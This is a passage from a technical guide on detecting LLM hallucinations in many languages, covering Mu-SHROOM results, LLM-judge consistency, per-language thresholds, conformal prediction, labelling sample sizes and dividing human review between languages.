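Flaws in the test items may explain a little of Sepedi's gap. Two annotators checked 500 pairs of statements per language, and both found an error or mismatch in 6% of the isiZulu pairs and 10% of the Sepedi pairs. The models are also small, and a large current model may have a smaller gap. In preliminary tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered every question correctly in isiZulu and Sepedi versions of two general-knowledge tests, though those tests did not cover details of government services.

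### Real errors in 14 languages

Rykov and colleagues compared shared and separate detectors on Mu-SHROOM, whose answers contain errors that models made without being asked to. Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues created the dataset for a competition with 43 teams, described in *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025). They wrote questions from Wikipedia pages, collected answers from 38 open models and picked fluent ones that seemed to contain errors. Usually three people then marked the fewest characters that would have to change to make each answer correct. Teams had to predict which characters the majority had marked.

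The table lists the winners by IoU.

| Team | Languages won | Method |
|---|---|---|
| UCSC | Catalan, Finnish, German, Italian, Swedish | Searches the web, then prompts a model to find unsupported text |
| MSA | Arabic, Basque | One model marks errors and three others vote, with no search |
| AILS-NTUA | Czech, Farsi | Translates into English and Chinese, then prompts a model |
| CCNU | Hindi | Several models in different roles, with outside knowledge |
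| Deloitte | French | A trained classifier that reads web search results |
| ATLANTIS | Spanish | Search combined with prompting or trained classifiers |
| iai_MSU | English | Search, self-correction and a combination of several results |
| YNU-HPCC | Chinese | Search and prompting |

No system ranked first in every language. UCSC had the best average rank but came sixth in Spanish and ninth in Chinese. Vázquez and colleagues generally found no evidence that differences in rank were statistically significant, so the table is weak evidence of which method suits which language.

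Looking up evidence seems to have helped in general. Six of the eight winning teams did so, and a submission that used retrieval had about a 70% chance of scoring higher than one that did not, after adjustment for each language's difficulty. The teams that built a search step may also have been better in other ways. But when Huang and colleagues tested the same method in English with and without search results, adding the results raised its IoU from 44% to 56%. The winning team in Hindi also reports in *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) that a small test showed the importance of adding knowledge.

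The other two winning teams, AILS-NTUA and MSA, did not use search. Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025), in *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, had one of four models mark the errors from memory, while the other three estimated how likely each mark was to be right. In some languages, results depended heavily on which model did the marking. In Italian, IoU was 74% with GPT-4o and 48% with Qwen-2.5-Max, but in Hindi Qwen-2.5-Max was the best of the four. A team that picks its judge based on Italian results could therefore choose the wrong one for Hindi.

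#### Disagreement among annotators

The best IoU ranged from 53% in Spanish to 78% in Italian. Annotators also disagreed more in Spanish, so its lower score does not show that errors are harder to find there. Their agreement was 87% in Italian but 58% in Chinese, 51% in Spanish and 49% in English. Across the 14 languages, agreement and the teams' average IoU correlate at about 0.8. The languages with the least agreement are among the richest in data, so low scores here are weak evidence of how much data a language has.

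Part of the difference in agreement comes from how Vázquez and colleagues measured it. They took every character that anyone had marked and averaged the share of annotators who had marked it. With three annotators, this average cannot fall below 33%, but with 12, as for some English answers, it can fall to 8%. Agreement rose when they recalculated it with fewer annotators in English, Spanish and Chinese, but not enough to explain the whole difference. Within each language, the correlation between agreement on an answer and a system's IoU for it was only 0.16 to 0.37, so other factors also affect IoU.

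The questions and models differed by language. A single model, ProjectIndus, wrote 128 of the 150 Hindi test answers, so the high scores in Hindi may partly reflect that model's errors.

Huang and colleagues also marked the English practice answers themselves. Their average IoU was 43%, compared with 57% for their best system, and they conclude that a simple prompt with good evidence can be more accurate than people. But they did not have the exact reference pages and may have followed different guidelines, so the result mainly shows that people working from different instructions mark different words. That is still a reason for teams to be cautious about testing a judge against only one reviewer per language.

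Some answers are also hard to read. In random samples of 100 outputs per language, Vázquez and colleagues counted one fluency error in Spanish and 68 in Basque. The Basque sample had more fluency errors than factual errors, of which there were 46. A judge cannot sensibly label a sentence true or false if the sentence is too garbled to understand, so it needs a separate label for such cases.

### Translating before checking

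Two results from Mu-SHROOM seem to conflict on whether translation helps detect errors. Huang and colleagues translated each question into English before searching, then marked errors in the original answer. With GPT-4o-mini, average IoU fell from 58% to 56%. The largest drop was in Farsi, from 58% to 50%, while Arabic and Finnish improved by two points. AILS-NTUA won in Farsi, with an IoU of 71%, using a method that translated the text into other languages.

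The two teams translated at different stages and used different prompts, so neither result shows whether translation helps in general. Most of the differences in the first comparison are also too small to interpret, since even the English score changed by a point with nothing to translate. The eight-point drop in Farsi is harder to dismiss. One possible cause is badly translated names, as with Irion County.

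Machine translation also sometimes removes an error from the answer, as may have happened in some of ul Islam and colleagues' training examples. The judge would then approve a correct English sentence while the user reads a wrong one in Bengali. To check for this, a team can run the judge with and without translation on the same labelled answers and look at the errors caught only one way. If the judge misses many wrong names in translated answers, the team can keep each name's original spelling next to the English one.

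### Judging with the correct text in view

*Halluverse-M^3* tests models without requiring them to search for evidence. Each of 14 models received a correct text and an altered copy, and had to choose which of three kinds of error the copy contained. This is easier than finding an error, and guessing would be right about a third of the time. The texts were answers to questions and summaries of conversations. The table gives the accuracy of three of the models in percent.

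| | English | Arabic | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | 88.6 | 85.1 | 84.6 | 81.2 |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 80.2 | 76.0 | 75.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, answers | 79.5 | 75.8 | 75.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, summaries | 70.3 | 66.0 | 64.7 | 61.2 |
| Mistral-7B, answers | 65.5 | 61.5 | 60.3 | 56.7 |
| Mistral-7B, summaries | 56.1 | 51.4 | 50.2 | 46.8 |

GPT-4o scored highest in every column of the full results, but it had inserted the errors, which probably helped it recognise them. For all three models in the table, accuracy was 7 to 9 points lower in Hindi than in English. Some of that gap may come from the labels, since the Hindi annotators agreed with each other less than the English ones.

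With the correct text in view, GPT-4o's gap between English and Hindi answers was 6.5 points for wrong names, 7.7 for wrong relations and 7.0 for unsupported statements. Wrong names had the smallest gap of the three, whereas they had the largest in the results from South Africa. This fits the idea that judges miss wrong names in low-resource languages mainly because they do not know the right ones. The comparison is loose, though, because the languages, models and tasks all differ.

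### Whether judges agree with people and with themselves

If a judge calls an answer correct in German, it should also accept a faithful Hindi translation of it. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this with five models, five tasks and 25 languages. They measured consistency with *Fleiss' kappa*, which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

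kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The average kappa was only about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Consistency was particularly poor in low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor models trained specifically for many languages were reliably more consistent.

The low average kappa is less alarming than it sounds, because every answer in the test was a correct reference answer. A good judge therefore says "correct" almost every time, which makes chance agreement very high, so even a few disagreements can make kappa low. The last column of the table shows how often a judge gave the same verdict on an answer in two languages, calculated from the published figures for question answering in 11 languages.

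| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 96.9% | 0.30 | 96% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 93.5% | 0.36 | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.0% | 0.07 | 69% |

GPT-4o has the highest kappa but changed its verdict more often than GPT-3.5. Llama-3.3-70B is a poor judge here, since it rejected about one correct answer in five. The test measures only wrongful rejections of this kind. A useful test also needs wrong answers, because a judge that accepted everything would give the same verdict in every language and catch no errors.

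Fu and Liu also found that yes-or-no verdicts were generally more consistent than grades from 1 to 5. This is partly because five options leave more room to disagree, but it is still a reason to ask a judge for a yes-or-no verdict. Combining several judges also improved consistency.

#### Agreement with human reviewers

Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, so a team also needs to compare its judge's verdicts with people's. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, cites a study in which people and models chose the better of two answers. The average kappa between them was 0.49, and agreement was significantly lower in two Indian languages, Bengali and Odia. The review also lists studies that used a model judge in several languages without comparing its verdicts with people's.

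The largest official comparison is a test by an international network of AI safety institutes, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). Institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. A third model judged whether each response was safe and relevant and whether it was a refusal, and people judged the same responses. The criteria did not include factual truth, so the results are only indirect evidence about hallucination.

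The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief by an industry group, notes that the language model judge's judgments differed materially from people's in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has plenty of data, so resource level alone does not predict where a judge will fail. But most languages had only a few annotators, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw a response again, and the gap in Japanese may partly reflect how strict its annotators were.

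Vij and colleagues conclude that a model judge is a promising starting point but still needs human oversight, especially for responses with mixed signals. In Telugu and several other languages, for example, models gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions anyway. A mostly correct answer with one wrong date may be similarly hard for a fact-checking judge to assess. Vij and colleagues recommend varying the judge model, the wording of its prompt and the prompt's language to see whether the verdicts change. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) announced the exercise in February 2025, so the models are now dated.

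#### A smaller judge in Armenian

Some teams use a cheaper judge called an *entailment model*, a small model trained to label whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?*, Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma (2026) used one to compare models' answers with reference answers in Burmese and Armenian, and people then checked the Armenian results.

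When Llama 3.1 70B had a supporting paragraph to work from, the entailment model labelled 13 of its 50 Armenian answers as contradictions. People judged nine of those 13 correct, so at most four were real errors, a precision of 31% or less. The model labelled another 26 answers neutral, of which people judged 21 correct. The measured hallucination rate would be 26% if only contradictions count as errors, but 78% if neutral answers count too. These figures are only a rough guide, because the corresponding ones for Gemini 2.5 are inconsistent, with 15 contradictions in total but 17 that people judged correct.

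Vague answers can also make a model look better than it is, because they rarely contradict anything. Trivedi and colleagues counted only contradictions as hallucinations. SeaLLM, a small model for Southeast Asian languages, had a hallucination rate of just 5% in Burmese with the simplest prompt, but 40% to 50% of its answers were very generic.

### Finding evidence in smaller languages

*FActScore* (2023) was an early method for scoring long English texts claim by claim. The score is the share of claims that the evidence supports. Ralethe and Buys point out that FActScore and similar tools were not set up to compare languages. A smaller reference source can lower the score of an equally accurate answer. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, nine of them true. It scores 90% in English if English Wikipedia confirms all nine, but the same answer in Bengali scores 50% if Bengali Wikipedia covers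 only five of them.

Even the idealised knowledge base in the South African test covered less in the smaller languages. It had about 127,000 facts in English and between 72,000 and 98,000 in each of the others. It had entries for 93% of the names and terms in the English statements and 86% of those in Sepedi. For procedures, such as how to apply for a document, the figures were 86% and 77%. Even when a department has an entry, the entry may not contain the fact the judge needs.

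A monitor should report "contradicted" and "not found" as separate results. A contradicted claim is probably an error, but a search may find no evidence about a claim only because nobody has written about the subject in the language searched.

Small sources can also be wrong, and a mistake may survive for years when there are few editors. A machine-translated page may contain the same kind of error that the monitor is supposed to catch. A monitor could accept only articles that pass a quality filter, like the one ul Islam and colleagues used to choose pages for their questions, but it would lose coverage.

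English sources can fill many of these gaps, but they are weaker on local subjects. About three quarters of the Hindi questions in Mu-SHROOM had no equivalent in the other languages, which suggests how much topics can differ. For public services, official documents may be better than any encyclopedia. The South African government's website, for example, has professional translations of the same information in several languages. Because fees and deadlines change, the monitor should also check the date of a page.

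Searching in both languages is usually worth the extra work. The monitor can keep the original spelling of each name in the local-language query, use the English spelling in the English query, and send the claim to a reviewer when the two sources disagree. A team can measure how much the sources cover by searching for 50 known true claims in each language. If the search finds support for 45 of them in English and 30 in Bengali, the monitor will label 40% of the true Bengali claims "not found", however good the judge is.

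## Setting thresholds, test sets and human review for each language

After a detector or judge scores the outputs, a team has to decide which ones to hold back and who will read them. The team needs separate figures for each language to make these decisions, even if the languages share a detector. Most of the cost comes from labelling, because measuring a detector's recall in one language to within about 8 percentage points often takes more than a thousand labelled outputs.

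### Why one threshold can fail

A hypothetical detector's scores follow a bell curve for correct outputs and another for hallucinated ones, each with a standard deviation of 1 in both languages. In language A, correct outputs average 0 and hallucinated ones average 1.2. In language B, both averages are 0.6 lower. The gap between the averages is the same, so AUROC is 0.80 in both languages. The table shows the effect of different thresholds.

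| | Threshold | Hallucinations caught | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 1.0 | 58% | 16% |
| Language B | 1.0 | 34% | 5% |
| Language B | 0.4 | 58% | 16% |

With language A's threshold, the monitor misses about two thirds of the hallucinations in language B. People may not notice, because the monitor also raises fewer false alarms in B. If 10% of outputs in each language are hallucinated, the monitor flags 20% of outputs in A and 8% in B, so the model seems to hallucinate less in B even though the rates are the same.

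Lowering B's threshold to 0.4 solves this problem completely, because B's scores differ from A's only by a constant. Lowering a threshold would not help in the simplified English and Urdu example from Datta and colleagues. Correct answers in that example score high in one language and low in the other, so the detector needs retraining.

### Whether scores mean the same thing in different languages

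Scores from quality estimation (QE) systems can differ considerably between languages for translations of similar quality. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested this with 102 English sentences and their human translations into nine languages. GPT-4o inserted serious errors, such as omissions or mistranslations, and native speakers rejected the unsuitable ones. The researchers then combined the remaining errors to make translations with one to five errors each. The table shows average scores from CometKiwi-23, a later version of CometKiwi. Higher scores are better.

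| Serious errors | Sinhala | Japanese | Spanish | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.1 | 67.7 | 65.0 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| 2 | 64.2 | 57.3 | 53.3 | 48.5 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 55.8 | 49.4 | 43.9 | 38.5 | 38.1 |

A monitor that flagged every translation scoring below 62 would catch a typical German translation with one serious error but miss a typical Sinhala one with two. Part of the gap may come from the test itself, because only one person checked the Sinhala errors, compared with two for German, and some of the Sinhala errors may have been milder. But comparable German and Russian translations that professionals had marked also received different scores, so the problem is not limited to artificial errors.

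The size of the gap depends on the QE model. When translations contain three errors, CometKiwi-23 scores Sinhala 17 points above German, which is about three quarters of the drop in a German translation's score from two extra errors. With the 2022 version, the gap is 3 points, about a quarter of the corresponding drop. A team therefore has to repeat this comparison when it upgrades its QE model, even if the new version is better overall.

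*XQ-MEval* corrects the scores by subtracting each language's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

z = (score − mean) / standard deviation

This slightly improved agreement with the known number of errors. For CometKiwi-23, the rank correlation over individual translations in all nine languages rose from 0.38 to 0.40.

The correction also works only if the means come from outputs of similar quality in every language. The researchers ensured this by building equal numbers of translations at each quality level. A team that calculated the means from its ordinary traffic would remove real differences between languages along with the bias. In the example above, suppose the model hallucinates in 10% of outputs in A and 40% in B. The average scores are 0.12 in A and −0.12 in B, so subtracting them corrects only 0.24 of the 0.6 shift. The monitor would catch 44% of the hallucinations in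 B, up from 34% but well short of 58%.

Confidence scores have a similar problem, though it can lead to unnecessary review instead of missed errors. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three commercial classifiers identify what users wanted from a voice assistant. They sent 1,000 requests in each of 51 languages and automatically accepted answers with a probability of at least 0.9. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose the right option for "hey siri what's the time" in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so a person would have to check the Swahili and Javanese answers.

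gpt-6-luna cleared the threshold on 59% of requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Some of that difference is justified, since the classifier was less accurate in most other languages. But among requests that a classifier answered correctly in both languages, the English versions still cleared the threshold 9 to 12 percentage points more often on average. The non-English requests were translations, which could have sounded unnatural, so Yao and colleagues also tried 622 requests that native speakers had written in 16 African languages. English translations of these requests still cleared the threshold 25 to 33 points more often than the originals.

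For gpt-6-luna, a standard calibration test, which compares stated probabilities with actual accuracy, did not reveal the problem. A classifier can be well calibrated in two languages but confident much less often in one of them, so a team should also measure the share of outputs that passes the threshold in each language.

### Setting a threshold from labelled examples

*Conformal prediction* uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that meets a target, such as including the right answer 90% of the time. In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Navya (2026) applied it to a simple program that sorts news in 16 African languages by topic. They recorded the probability the program gave the correct topic for each labelled article, then set a cutoff that about 90% of those probabilities reached. For a new article, the program lists every topic whose probability reaches the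 cutoff. If the list has exactly one topic, the program assigns it, and otherwise a person decides.

With one cutoff for all languages, the list contained the correct topic 90.2% of the time on average, but only 77.5% of the time in Somali. With a separate cutoff for each language, every language came within about a percentage point of 90%. The program's accuracy on the Somali articles it sorted by itself rose from 79.5% to 94.4%, but people had to review 43% of Somali articles instead of 10%.

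A hallucination monitor can use the same idea to aim for a target recall. With 99 known hallucinations in a language, the team sorts them by detector score and sets the threshold at the 20th lowest. A new hallucination is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among them, so it has an 80% chance of reaching the threshold. This figure is an average over possible samples, and for any one sample of 99, the true recall will usually be between about 72% and 87%.

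The method depends on the labelled examples resembling the traffic being monitored. Vangala and Navya also tested a tweet sentiment classifier. When they set thresholds on one official part of the dataset and tested them on another, coverage in Moroccan Arabic fell to 79.8%. When they mixed the two parts and split them at random, coverage returned to 90%. Labels from last year's users or a public benchmark may give the wrong threshold for today's traffic.

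Meeting the target on average can also hide failures within a language. Zerva and Martins (2023), in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, used the method to put a range around each predicted translation score, aiming for 90% of the ranges to include the human score. Calibrating each language pair separately brought every pair close to that target. But before any such adjustment, the ranges included the human score for fewer than half of the worst translations, which are the most important to catch. Adjusting for predicted quality raised that share, but it remained well below 90%.

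A threshold can't make up for a detector that separates good and bad outputs poorly. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), the sets of possible answers met the target of including the correct answer 90% of the time in both languages. To meet it, a Qwen model had to keep 63% of the options in English and 78% in Arabic, while Jais, an open Arabic–English model, had to keep 86% and 89%. Keeping a random 90% of the options would also meet the target, so the Jais sets were almost useless. The Arabic and English questions came from different tests, which makes the gap between the languages harder to interpret.

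### How many outputs to label

The 95% margin of error for a recall *r* measured on *n* known errors is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(*r* (1 − *r*) / *n*)

With 100 known errors and a measured recall of 80%, the margin is about 8 points, so the true recall is probably between 72% and 88%. Halving the margin takes four times as many errors. To find the errors, people usually have to label a random sample of outputs, most of which will be correct. The table shows how many outputs they need to label.

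| Share of outputs hallucinated | To find 100 errors (±8 points) | To find 400 errors (±4 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 8% | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| 20% | 500 | 2,000 |

Labeling 1,250 outputs at two minutes each takes about 42 hours per language. The same sample gives a much more precise estimate of the false alarm rate, because 1,150 of the outputs are correct. If the detector flags 5% of those, the margin of error is only 1.3 percentage points.

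Labelling only flagged outputs is quicker, but it measures the detector's precision and not how many errors it missed. A compromise is to label a larger share of the high-scoring outputs than of the rest, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, did this for 46,479 translations from Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon. The sample included the 500 translations that a preliminary score ranked as riskiest and 500 from each of five lower bands. Three language models, using a published human translation as an aid, found major errors in 28% of the riskiest group but in only 1.4% to 4.6% of the others.

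Major errors appeared in 6.9% of the sample. Weighting by the size of each band gives an estimate of 2.9% for the whole collection. The riskiest 500 translations contain 140 major errors, only about a tenth of the estimated total, because the lower bands are much larger. The sample from the lowest band contained nine major errors, each representing about 19 in the collection. This sampling method is good for collecting examples of errors, but an estimate of recall still depends heavily on a few errors among the low-scoring outputs.

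A team that only needs an upper limit on the error rate among released answers can use fewer labels. If 5% of released answers were wrong, a random sample of 45 would contain no errors only 9.9% of the time (0.95⁴⁵). Finding none in 45 is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 5%. A team that wants to allow for one error must decide beforehand to use a sample of 77.

In all 51 languages, Yao and colleagues tested setting the threshold so that exactly 5% of the accepted answers in the sample were wrong. The error rate on new requests exceeded 5% about half the time, as expected when the target is the limit itself. A stricter procedure, which allows for sampling error, yielded a justifiable threshold for 63% and 55% of language samples on two of the classifiers, with 300 labels per sample. For gpt-6-luna, the figure was only 18%, even with 500 labels. In the other cases, the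 procedure gave no justification for accepting any answers automatically.

### Pooling related languages

A team might combine the labels from three related languages and use one threshold for all three. With 35 known errors in each language, the margin of error is about 13 points for a single language but 8 points for the combined 105. If 8% of outputs contain errors, finding those 105 takes about 1,300 labelled outputs, compared with a total of 3,750 to find 100 in each language.

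The saving depends on the detector having about the same recall in all three languages. If its recalls were 90%, 80% and 65%, the combined figure would be about 78%, and users of the third language would get much less protection than the team believed. The team also has too few labels to check this assumption well. With 35 errors per language, two recalls have to differ by about 19 points before the difference is clearly more than chance.

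Related languages may need different thresholds, so it makes more sense to group languages by how similar their scores are on a small labelled sample than by family. Amharic and Tigrinya are both Semitic languages and use the same script, but with Vangala and Navya's separate thresholds, under 5% of Amharic news went to human review, compared with 26% of Tigrinya news. In *XQ-MEval*, French scores are closer to German scores than to Spanish ones.

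A less risky option is to combine a language's own result with the group's:

recall = (errors caught + *k* × group recall) / (errors + *k*)

If the detector caught 14 of 20 errors in one language and the group's recall is 80%, setting *k* to 20 gives (14 + 16) / 40, or 75%. The language's own results count for more as its labels accumulate. The value of *k* should be small if the languages in the group have differed a lot in the past.

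### Where to get test data

The best test set is a random sample of the model's answers to real users, labelled by native speakers who know the subject. It contains the questions people ask and the errors the model makes, but it is slow and expensive to build. Two people should label at least part of it, because annotators often disagree, as they did in Mu-SHROOM.

Machine-translating an English test is much cheaper. In a paper in *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025), Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues translated datasets for four tasks into 198 languages. They found that existing multilingual tests, which cover far fewer languages, tend to overestimate how well models perform in low-resource languages. A test that leaves out the hardest languages can therefore be more misleading than an imperfectly translated one. But the researchers also found that translated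 tests give misleading results in some conditions, and concluded that machine translation is not yet fully reliable for creating tests.

Translating a hallucination test is most likely to mislead when it changes whether an answer is right. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinations and flags 5% of correct answers in a language, but the translation program accidentally corrects one wrong answer in ten, and those answers are still labeled "hallucinated". Measured recall is then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 5% = 72.5%, although the detector is no worse than before. Bad translation can also make a detector look too good if it flags garbled sentences that happen to be labeled "hallucinated". A native speaker can get a rough idea of both problems by checking 100 translated items and their labels. Better translation also helps. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) reports more accurate evaluation results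 from tests translated with its improved method.

Human translation does not remove these problems entirely. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) examined FLORES+, a widely used set of human translations, in Asante Twi, Japanese, Jinghpaw and South Azerbaijani. Many of the translations fell short of FLORES+'s stated 90% quality standard, and annotators found many source sentences too specialised or too focused on the English-speaking world. *XQ-MEval* took its sentences from FLORES+, so some of its supposedly error-free Japanese translations may have contained mistakes before GPT-4o added any.

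Inserting errors with a language model is the cheapest way to cover many languages. Thoresen and Smart generated such data in 215 languages. A model can't reliably check its own work, so native speakers should reject inserted errors that leave the meaning unchanged or damage the rest of the sentence. In *XQ-MEval*, native speakers kept 753 of up to 816 inserted errors in Lao and 782 in Indonesian, so most were usable. Inserted errors may still differ from real ones, and the annotators said that translations with several of them could look unnatural.

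For a language with no test data, a team can first measure how well the model translates into it. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) compared translation scores with nine other multilingual tests for 14 models, and recommends translation as a first screen to decide where proper testing is most needed. Translation scores don't measure hallucination directly, so a language with a good score still needs answers labelled for hallucination.

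A sensible approach is to set the threshold using labelled answers from real users, and to use the translated test and inserted errors to check that nothing has broken after an update. The translated test also lets a team compare languages on the same questions, which it can't do with real traffic.

### Dividing human review between languages

Suppose a service gives a million answers in English, 5% of them hallucinated, and 10,000 in Icelandic, 20% of them hallucinated. Its monitor catches 80% of the hallucinations in English and 50% in Icelandic, and flags 5% of correct answers in both languages.

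| | English | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Missed | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Missed, as a share of all answers | 1% | 10% |
| Extra errors caught if recall rises by 10 points | 5,000 | 200 |
| Missed errors found by reading 1,000 unflagged answers | 11 | 116 |

If the team can improve the detector in only one language, the choice depends on its goal. Raising recall by 10 points prevents 25 times as many errors in English as in Icelandic, so English is the better choice for minimising total harm, unless an average error does more than 25 times as much damage in Icelandic. Icelandic is the better choice for protecting the users at greatest risk, because the share of all answers that are wrong and undetected falls from 10% to 8%, compared with a fall from 1% to 0.5% in English.

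Reading unflagged answers in Icelandic before those in English serves both goals. About one in nine unflagged Icelandic answers is wrong, compared with one in 91 in English, so reviewers reading at random find more than ten times as many errors per hour in Icelandic until they have read all 8,600 answers. Icelandic reviewers may cost more per hour, but they would have to cost ten times as much before English review found as many errors for the same money.

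A simple policy is to set a maximum risk for every language and spend the remaining budget where it prevents the most harm. If the limit is 3% of answers, reviewers have to find 700 of the 1,000 missed errors in Icelandic. If they read at random, they would need to check about 6,000 answers, which would take 200 hours at two minutes each. They would probably be faster if they started with the answers that scored just below the threshold.

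The monitor flags 87,500 answers in English, which would take about 2,900 hours to review, and 1,400 in Icelandic, which would take about 47. If there are too few reviewers to read them all, they should start with the riskiest. Metzger tested several ways of ranking Pali translations by risk. If the translations were ranked by how unusual the source text was, reviewers who read the top 20% would catch an estimated 49% of major errors. Adding how far each translation differed from two other models' versions raised this to 61%. Even then, only 9% of the translations they reviewed would have a major error.

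Three strong language models produced the best ranking by scoring each translation without a human reference translation. The top 10% contained 81.6% of the major errors, but this figure is optimistic for two reasons. The sample deliberately included many high-risk translations, whose errors may be easier to catch than those in the rest of the collection. The same three models had also decided which translations contained errors, although they used a human reference translation for that step. When Metzger personally checked 500 translations, the ranking was still the best of those tested. A panel of weaker models, similar to those that had produced the translations, did clearly worse. A team that uses a model to set the order of review should therefore use one stronger than the model it is monitoring, if it can.

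### When to release, retry or fall back

When the monitor flags an answer and no reviewer is free, the service can withhold it, try again or give the user something else. Trying again in the same way gives users more answers without making them more reliable. In the Icelandic example, 1,000 of the 8,600 answers that pass the monitor are wrong, or 11.6%. If the service retries every flagged question until an answer passes, and the attempts are independent, the replacements will also be wrong 11.6% of the time. To reduce the error rate, the service has to change something on the second attempt, such as adding a source document or using a better model or a different detector.

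*Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (Yu, 2026) describes the rules in a working system that translates long documents. The system holds back the first 64 characters of each translation and checks that the model is not just repeating its instructions or the source text. It then checks the complete output for leftover source text and large omissions. If a check fails, the system tries another model, using each at most once and keeping to a shared time limit. It keeps any complete paragraphs it can match to the source. If every model fails, it uses an ordinary machine translation service and marks the result so the user can tell where it came from.

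Some of these checks have to differ by language. To recognise leftover Japanese, the system looks for kana, because the other Japanese characters are also used in Chinese. It also rejects a translation as incomplete if it keeps under 70% of the paragraphs and has fewer than 15% as many characters as the source. The character limit is much stricter for some languages than others. A complete Chinese translation of an English text often has only about a third as many characters, so it falls below the limit after losing a little over half its content. A German translation is usually about as long as the English, so it has to lose about 85% of its content to fall below the limit.

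This system passed all 38 public tests, but Yu wrote them to check that it follows its own rules. They do not measure how often it catches bad translations in practice. The rules are still a useful model, particularly the limit on attempts and the visible mark on replacements.

Another option is to translate the user's text into English before a classifier or detector processes it. When Yao and colleagues did this, the gap at the 0.9 threshold fell from 9–12 points to about 1 point. Bell, Sánchez and colleagues report that translating first detected toxic text better in 13 of 16 languages than using a classifier trained on different data. The benefit was larger for languages with more resources and better machine translation, so translation helps least in the languages where a team is most likely to need it. Neither study tested hallucination detection, where translation can also hide an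 error or introduce one.

### Acceptance checks and warning signs

A team should decide what counts as good enough before it sees the results. The table gives example checks that each language has to pass before launch. The limits are illustrative, and a medical service would need stricter ones.

| Check | Result needed |
|---|---|
| Recall | At least 79 of 100 known errors caught, which makes a true recall below 70% unlikely |
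| Released answers | No errors in a random sample of 45, or at most one in 77 if the team chose that size beforehand |
| Planted errors | All wrong doses, dates and amounts flagged |
| Review | Reviewers can read all the flagged answers within the promised time |
| Fallback | Native speakers understand the notice that replaces a withheld answer |

Results should always be reported separately for each language, because an average can hide a failure like the one in Somali. When 30 languages are compared with English at the usual 95% level, one or two may appear to differ by chance, so a surprising result should be checked on a second sample before anyone changes the threshold. The report should also state who labelled the data and how often the labellers agreed. *Déjà Vu* (2025), which compares multilingual testing with the older field of translation evaluation, finds that tests of multilingual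 models still lack detailed reporting, common standards and checks of the evaluation methods themselves.

If the team updates only the detector, it can retest by running the new version on answers it has already labelled, which takes almost no extra work. If it updates the model that writes the answers, people have to label the new answers because the old labels don't apply to them. The team can start with a small sample in every language and label more where the results look different. Suppliers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so it is worth labelling a small sample every month even when nothing seems to have changed.

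Between tests, a few figures can reveal problems without new labels. Warning signs in a language include a sudden change in the share of flagged answers, a shift in the average score, a jump in refusals or answers in the wrong language, and reviewers rejecting a much larger share of flags than before. A sudden fall in flagged answers needs investigating as much as a rise. Few complaints in a small language are weak evidence that the system is working well, because the service may have few users who speak that language, or a complaint form that exists only in English.

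### Languages without a qualified reviewer

In some languages, the team may find no reviewer who knows both the language and the subject. Sending an answer to human review then amounts to withholding it, and the service should tell the user that instead of leaving the request in a queue. Lowering standards to answer more requests would be a mistake. When Vangala and Navya used a shared threshold on tweets in Oromo, a language their classifier had not been trained on, the classifier labelled 9% of the tweets automatically and was right on only 34% of those, about the same as guessing. With a threshold set on Oromo labels, it sent 97% of the tweets to a person.

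That result shows that the classifier can't do the job. A service in this position can limit itself to text that people have already translated and approved, such as official instructions for taking a medicine. For other questions, it can show the original source or an English answer, with a clear note that nobody has checked a version in the user's language. A reviewer who doesn't speak the language can still compare numbers, dates and names with the source. Universities, community organisations and speakers living abroad may provide a few hours of checking a month, which is enough to label a sample of 45 released answers and find out whether the service should offer that language at all.
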